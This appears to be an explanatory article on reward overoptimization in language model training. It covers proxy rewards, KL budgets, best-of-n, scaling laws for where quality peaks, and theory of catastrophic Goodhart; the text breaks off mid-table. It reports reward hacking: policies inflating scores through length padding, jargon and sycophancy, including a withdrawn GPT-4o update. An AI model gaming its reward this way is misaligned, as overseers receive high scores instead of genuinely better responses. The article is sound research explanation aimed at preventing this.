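# How Reward Robustness Sets the Safe Amount of Optimization Pressure

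## What does it mean to optimize a reward too hard?

Reward overoptimization means training a language model to earn higher scores past the point where higher scores mean better responses. At first, the responses improve as the scores rise, but eventually the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

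Anyone who trains a model to optimize a reward has to choose how large each update should be, how many updates to run and how many responses to sample. If these values are too low, training stops before the model reaches its best performance, but raising them risks going past that point. Higher values might be safe if the reward were harder to exploit.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is whatever the designers want the responses to achieve, such as being correct and useful. Usually nobody can measure it directly, especially for the many thousands of responses in a training run, so developers optimize a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the true one. Sometimes the proxy is a program, such as one that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone, the usual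 proxy is a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons of responses to predict how good a response is.

The standard method for training with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then train a reward model on human preferences they collect, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on rewards that programs compute.

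The data for the reward model are pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

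where r is the score, y⁺ the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is two points ahead, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Since only differences enter the formula, the data cannot fix the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their survey of the statistics of the method.

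### Two ways to optimize, and three controls

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each against the others. Many recipes also add a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting policy.

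The other method, best-of-n, does not change the policy's parameters. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response.

Three controls determine how hard either method pushes the policy toward high scores:

- The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update.
- The number of steps sets how many updates there are. Developers may also count in epochs, meaning passes over the same data.
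- The number of samples is n in best-of-n, and in GRPO it is the group size, the number of responses per prompt in one update. A larger n is a wider search for a high score. A larger group mainly gives a steadier estimate of which responses are better than average.

For a sense of scale, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003.

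### KL divergence as a gauge

Learning rates and sample counts come in different units, so researchers often measure their combined result: how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the starting one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means no change. A value of 0.69, the logarithm of 2, means that the responses of the new policy are on (geometric) average twice as probable as they were before. A KL budget is the amount of such movement that a team allows.

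For best-of-n the literature uses a simple formula, KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL in nats | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 times |
| 100 | 3.62 | 37 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 368 times |

The growth is slow. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and adds only 2.3 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL. They gave the example of a prompt with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good one every time, so the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true KL when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers generally meet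 that condition at moderate n, but yes-or-no answers do not.

KL is a convenient measure of optimization within a single method, but not across methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that quality follows a smooth curve in KL for best-of-n and a different one for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and in the paper's runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore used far more KL for the same gain. Lambert puts the difference at about ten times in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the RLHF book. A budget of 6 nats, which is generous for best-of-n, therefore can't be used to decide when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

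A more basic reason for the mismatch is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting the score or quality. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a very small change in the right place can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. When they plotted quality against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

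### How the score and the quality come apart

Answer length is the simplest example. Suppose annotators usually preferred the longer answer in a pair because it was more informative. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. At first, optimization turns curt answers into full ones, and both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once there is no useful content left to add, further optimization adds padding and repetition, which raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. This regime is called overoptimization, and it begins after the peak, the amount of optimization at which the true reward is highest.

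Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, since the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. Overoptimization improves a model's scores on new examples too, but the measure was imperfect from the start.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a rising reward comes from longer answers. It sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and checked how much the reward improved within each band. On WebGPT, a collection of long-form answers with human preference labels, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. The reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, about 2%, came from improvement among answers of similar length. On technical questions from Stack Exchange the share was 53%, so the size of the effect depends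 heavily on the data. The WebGPT result shows that PPO raised the reward mostly by lengthening answers, but it doesn't show that quality fell, since simulated judges still preferred the PPO answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. A reward computed from length alone did nearly as well, at 56%, and the judges may also have been biased toward longer answers.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear fall in accuracy during a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. On a larger pool of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had answered correctly before, and got 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the logged KL was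 only 0.007 nats. Training software often logs KL per token instead of per response, so this number may not be on the same scale as the best-of-n table, but even so, a low KL reading is not proof of safety.

Best-of-n can go wrong in the same way, although it changes no parameters. To observe this, Gao and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute at will, so they replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge". With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). At 30,000 samples, the top choice was a remark about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores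 on single prompts are noisy, so the steady rise and fall in gold score shows only in averages over many prompts.

The problem has also affected a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the training had included a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and under reinforcement learning that signal overpowered the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, but some expert testers reported that it felt off.

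### Accuracy and robustness

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the right order. The pairs typically come from a fixed benchmark, but during training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ much from the benchmark's. A robust reward keeps tracking the true reward on outputs that an optimizer has searched for.

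A reward model can be accurate on random pairs of responses and still fail under optimization. Suppose that one response in a hundred is nonsense to which the reward model gives its highest score, and that it ranks everything else perfectly. It is right on 98% of random pairs. With this same reward model, best-of-4 returns nonsense on 4% of prompts, best-of-16 on 15%, best-of-100 on 63%, and best-of-1,000 almost always. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a small average error gives little protection, because optimization concentrates on responses that the reward model greatly overrates.

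Real reward models make errors of this sort even on inputs that no optimizer has searched for. *reWordBench* (2025) altered examples from a popular benchmark in ways that should not change which response is better. Changing only the format of the answers to math problems cut one model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%, and under some other alterations top models did worse than chance.

Repairing a known flaw in a reward doesn't necessarily make it safer to optimize either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a length bias in all five reward models it tested, but several of the newer models favored short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Lamparth and colleagues tested how such a repair affects the trained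 policy by subtracting a length penalty from the reward in the GRPO experiment described above. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, at the same learning rate and number of steps, confidence and accuracy had not changed. The safety of those settings therefore depended on the reward, and the apparent improvement to the reward made them less safe. The same work proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set, so the tester has to examine what the optimized policy produces.

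A reward model's accuracy is still useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But all their models shared one architecture and one source of labels, so the finding is a poor basis for comparing different kinds of reward models.

### A later peak or a higher one

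As the amount of optimization increases, true reward rises to a peak and then falls. A better reward could move the peak toward more optimization, so that higher learning rates, longer training or more samples do no harm. It could also raise the peak, so that the best attainable policy is better. A reward can bring either benefit without the other.

Suppose that with an ordinary reward model, answer quality peaks at n = 16 samples, where people prefer the selected answer to a random one 65% of the time. If a replacement moves the peak to n = 1,000 but leaves it at 65%, a badly chosen n does less harm, but a team that raises n to the new peak generates 1,000 samples to get the quality that 16 already provided. If a different replacement keeps the peak at n = 16 but raises it to 75%, users get better answers and the team has no reason to sample more. A test at a single n cannot distinguish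 these cases. At n = 100, well past the ordinary model's peak, either replacement could give better answers than the other. To find out which benefit it had gained, the team would have to increase n for each reward model until quality started to fall.

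## How does the peak move when the reward model improves?

Gao and colleagues measured the peak for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs of responses, each labeled with the response that a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model scored higher. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimization progressed.

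### The fitted curves

Two short formulas describe the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in average gold score, in standard deviations. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how much early optimization improves quality, and β sets how soon the returns shrink and turn negative. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. If the proxy score equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, α would be lower and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall, so there would be no peak.

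The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives without that defect fitted worse or needed an extra constant. The reinforcement learning formula also fits training directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Theory suggests a single peak for best-of-n, because *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once.

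### Where the peaks lie

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d* = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd*.

The KL at the peak is the square of d*. (One caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the peak's position, not its height.)

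The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose α is 1 and a better reward model lowers β by a fifth. The last column shows the gain for a team that keeps the amount of optimization that was best for the old reward model.

| Method | β | KL at the peak | Samples at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at the old peak's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, old reward model | 0.25 | 4.0 nats | 147 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
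| Best-of-n, better reward model | 0.20 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, old reward model | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | n/a | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, better reward model | 0.40 | 20 nats | n/a | 1.79 | 1.63 |

In the best-of-n case, the peak moves to almost ten times as many samples, while the gain at the peak rises by only a quarter. Most of that increase needs no extra samples, since the better reward model already gives a gain of 1.20 at the old peak of 147 samples. The next 1,250 or so samples add 0.05. The team could also use the better reward model to save computation, because it matches the old model's best result with about 18 samples.

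Reinforcement learning has more to gain from further optimization. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the peak in the example comes after about 65% more steps. A team that kept its old stopping point would get 1.63 instead of 1.79.

The formulas also predict how much quality is lost by optimizing past the peak. With the old reward model, a team that used 1,400 samples instead of 147 would still have a gain of 0.94. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting quality only at four times the peak's KL, which here would take about 24 million samples. A reinforcement learning run falls back to its starting quality after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak, which an ordinary training budget easily allows. Setting the amount of optimization too high is therefore much more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

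Lowering β alone makes the peak both later and higher. The best-of-n peak rises without moving only if α and β grow in the same proportion. For example, with α at 1.25 and β at 0.3125, the peak stays at 147 samples and the gain rises to 1.25. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.16, the peak moves to 1,400 samples and the gain stays at 1.00. A team that fits the curve for two reward models can therefore tell whether the new one makes the peak later, higher, or both.

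### Larger reward models

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all reward model sizes, while β fell steadily as the reward models grew. By the formulas above, a larger reward model therefore has a later and higher peak. This benefit doesn't show early in a run. At a KL of 1 nat, log d is zero and the formula gives a gain of α for any β, so a short training run could make a small reward model look as good as a large one.

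For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β again fell as size increased. These trends let us predict the peak for a reward model before anyone optimizes against it, at least within the same model family and with the same data. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't change the curve of gold score against KL, and only made the run settle at a lower KL.

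More recently, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported an experiment that trained policies to write short stories. It used judges, which are language models that read two responses and write down which is better. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, supplied the labels for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm sampled pairs of stories from the current policy and raised the probability of the one the small judge preferred. The gold judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

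With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the results were:

| Judge size | Peak rating | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8 billion | 1,549 | 460 |
| 14 billion | 1,719 | 430 |

The 231-point difference between the smallest and largest of these judges means that the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy trained with the largest one about 79% of the time. The peak was clearly higher with a larger judge, but there is no sign that it came later. However, the ratings end at about step 460, so some of these policies might have kept improving.

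The peak also came later with larger judges when the judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the policy peaked around step 320. By step 460, its rating on a separate scale had dropped from 803 to 501, while the judge's own rating of it kept rising. With 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges, the peaks were higher and came at steps 460 and 440. The 14-billion judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion one, so the benefit of size was less regular here.

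These ratings come from one training run per setting, and a high rating from the gold judge does not guarantee good writing. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge gave only a verdict, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge apparently penalized this repetition only slightly, and a human reader might have placed the peak earlier.

### Larger policies

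Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but the gap between proxy score and gold score was nearly the same for both. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

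Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of the grader mattered more than the size of the policy. In their experiments, a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and the policy earned reward for each criterion the grader credited. At every checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. On a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 200 when trained with the weak grader, but was still improving at the last checkpoint when trained with a stronger one.

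The results of Raychev and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained policies of four sizes with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion policy improved until step 450, so the early peak seems to depend on the judge as well as the policy.

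Part of the disagreement may arise because Gao and colleagues reported the peak's position in KL, while Raychev and colleagues reported it in training steps. A policy that moves further with each step reaches the same KL in fewer steps. This explanation is uncertain, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the larger policy moved less per step than the smaller one. The cautious choice for a team moving to a larger policy is not to assume that the old number of steps is still safe.

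### More preference data

Training on more comparisons also makes a reward model harder to exploit. When Gao and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter reward model on more data, gold scores were higher and fell less under optimization. Unlike with model size, they found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them produced little gain. Repeating the data didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss on held-out pairs of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip, and four passes gave 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and led to substantially better gold scores after optimization. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the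 threshold, although this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to the setup. The data in these experiments were fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh comparisons during training would raise the final gain, provided α and β stay the same from round to round.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the trends for size and data with openly available models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and they drew up to 12,500 samples. With perfectly consistent labels, they had difficulty observing overoptimization under best-of-n, so they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which is about how often human annotators disagree. The position of the peak therefore depends on the quality of the labels as well as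 their number. An experiment with noiseless labels, like that of Gao and colleagues, may make a reward model look safer than it would be if trained on human labels.

A reward model's loss or accuracy on held-out pairs can separate a poor model from a good one, but small differences in either don't predict how many steps or samples of optimization the model can withstand. The weak evidence from Gao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that loss predicts the peak comes from comparing models whose losses differed widely. Coste and colleagues compared five 44-million-parameter reward models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. Their losses were close together, and the one with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Raychev and colleagues saw something similar when they saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training.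 The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

### A budget that grows with the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the rule for data that was missing from the earlier work. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused. If K is well above it, the data can't support any benefit from the extra movement. The KL budget should therefore grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons add log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, this means about ten times as many samples. The gain is small, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%.

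The argument starts from a simplified model with many possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks among the suitable responses without information about their rewards, so its average reward is the mean of that distribution. The proof then limits the gain in two independent ways.

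The first limit comes from the KL budget. To raise its average reward, a policy has to put more probability on unusually good responses, and under a normal distribution these become rare very quickly. A standard inequality for KL divergence says that, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The curves in Gao et al. show the same square-root growth with KL before β takes effect.

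The second limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. After a small adjustment for prompts that none of the compared responses suit, the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

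Both limits hold however the reward model is trained, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one. Aouad and colleagues also show that when M and K are large, a team can get within a factor of √2 of the upper limit by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair to learn their full ranking. The same holds for noisy labels, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

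This theory leaves out the fall after the peak. Beyond a budget of about log(pM), the limit on the gain is flat. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy reward is the expected true reward given the data, so more optimization never lowers the expected true reward. The rule therefore gives the point where more optimization stops helping. The harm beyond that point depends on the actual reward model's errors, which this theory doesn't measure but β does.

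To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, found the n with the highest average gold score, and recorded the gain at that peak. They also tried exponential tilting, which weights every response by the exponential of its proxy score to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some experiments, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

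The height of the peak followed √log M closely, with R² (the share of the variation that the formula explains) between 0.947 and 0.992 across all settings. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. For the 0.6-billion proxy, log M fitted about equally well, and very slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The data firmly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, and the exact form matters little to a team deciding how many comparisons to buy.

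The recommendation about the KL budget has much less support, because the fits describe the peak's height, not its position. No fit shows that the best n grew tenfold when the data did. The test may also have covered too small a range to show such growth, since 8,192 samples use 8.0 nats, while the natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. Unless p is small, the largest datasets would justify larger budgets than the experiment tested.

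Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from this variety, and a team that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, so the figure of 2.3 nats cannot be used as a stopping rule for a PPO or GRPO run.

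## Does theory guarantee that a safe amount exists?

Under mild conditions, a small enough amount of optimization improves the true reward. How much more is safe depends on the proxy reward's errors, especially how large they can get and which responses they affect.

### Why the first step helps

Exponential tilting, the idealized reinforcement learning described earlier, weights each response by e^(λs), where s is its proxy reward and λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is tiny, the probability of a response changes by a factor of about 1 + λ(s − average s), so the average true reward changes by about

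λ × Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over responses from the starting policy. If better responses tend to score higher, this is positive and the first step is an improvement. A reward model that beats chance on pairs of ordinary responses will normally meet this condition, so a team can check it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However strict the limit on how much information a proxy may contain about the true reward, some proxy within that limit, optimized at some pressure λ, beats the best policy that anyone could choose without information. The theorem doesn't cover every proxy, and it gives no way to find λ. Similarly, the covariance argument gives the slope of true reward at the start of optimization, but not the point where the slope turns negative.

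### Errors independent of quality

The most favorable case is an error that has nothing to do with how good the response is. Let X be the true reward of a response, Z the error and U = X + Z the proxy reward. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the average of X at a given value of U is a straight line in U with slope Cov(X, U)/Var(U). Because X and Z are independent, Cov(X, U) is just Var(X), so the slope is

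Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This slope is positive and never changes, which is why such noise makes optimization less efficient but never produces a peak.

For example, if the error has the same variance as the true reward, the slope is 0.5. Best-of-100 then improves the true reward by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and best-of-1,000 by 2.29. If a better reward model cuts the error variance to a quarter of Var(X), the gains rise to 2.24 and 2.90. The old model needs about 800 samples to match what the better one gains with 100. The better model raises the whole curve, but it can't widen the safe range, because every n was already safe.

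*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this result beyond the normal distribution. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

However, a practitioner can't count on independence. Gao and colleagues note that the falling gold scores in their experiments rule out this simple picture. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that light tails alone are not enough. In the example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average receive a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses receive no error. The error averages zero at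 every level of true reward.

Suppose a team keeps only responses that score above a threshold. The average true reward of those responses is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, 0.57 at 2 and 0.34 at 3. At high thresholds, nearly all the remaining responses are mediocre with large positive errors. (Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to zero as the threshold rises further, but a direct calculation shows it slowly climbing back toward 1.) True reward can therefore follow the familiar rise and fall without extreme errors, as long as errors are larger for mediocre responses than for excellent ones.

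### Heavy-tailed errors

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL budget gives no protection.

To see why, suppose that the average proxy reward starts at zero and that an optimizer raises it to 10 by moving probability to one overrated response with score t. That response needs a probability of a = 10/t. If its starting probability was q, the KL divergence is

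a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

The table compares two ways in which q might depend on the score.

| Score of the overrated response | Its new probability | KL if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if q = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, the optimizer always needs about 10 nats to gain its 10 points. With the heavy tail, the number of nats needed shrinks toward zero as the response becomes more extreme. If the overrated response is of average quality, none of these policies improves the true reward. A budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, would still allow these policies.

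Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the starting policy can barely change it. They call the combined outcome, a high proxy reward with almost no change in true reward, catastrophic Goodhart.

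The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Training learns only from sampled responses, so it is unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion response unless smaller changes lead toward it. With a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a set value. Once a few extreme responses account for most of the proxy reward, the policy can produce still more extreme ones by giving up quality elsewhere.

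They also analyze simple selection, where a team keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward of the selected responses peaks at some threshold, then falls back to its starting value as the threshold keeps rising. Too high a threshold can therefore erase the gain from selection, but it can't push the average below its starting value, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass when errors are independent.

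To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

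Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best ones were so improbable that giving one of them a probability of 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.026. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 1.7 million samples would produce the same KL divergence.

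This is reassuring about these two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests also measured the models' scores rather than their errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, but to check the errors, a team would need the true reward for responses that rarely appear in samples. A more practical option is to cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Capping has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

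### A known correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known positive correlation r on responses from the starting policy. They measure how far the optimized policy has moved by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = the average, over responses y drawn from π₀, of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²,

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the starting one. KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, but χ² depends on the ratio itself, so it reacts much more strongly when a rare response becomes common. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats while χ² rises from 10,000 to a million.

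The derivation is short. First standardize both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. Call them T (true) and P (proxy), and let e = P − rT be the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the starting policy e has mean 0 and variance

1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².

Under the optimized policy, the mean of e equals the average of e × (π/π₀ − 1) over the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the root mean squares of the two factors, √(1−r²) × √χ². The mean of e is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so

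true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √χ²).

A weaker correlation lowers the largest gain that can be guaranteed, despite the factor 1/r. Because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1−r²))/r, which shrinks as r falls.

A better proxy makes the subtracted term smaller. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts 1 − r² from 0.19 to 0.0199, so the policy can move about 9.5 times as far in χ² with the same worst-case error term inside the brackets.

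For best-of-n, χ² has an exact formula when no two responses tie. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the square of this factor and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1),

or about n/2. The 9.5-fold increase in χ² therefore allows roughly 9.5 times as many samples, for example 140 instead of 16. The next table gives the guaranteed true gain in standard deviations for a single prompt, if the proxy scores are normally distributed.

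| n | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
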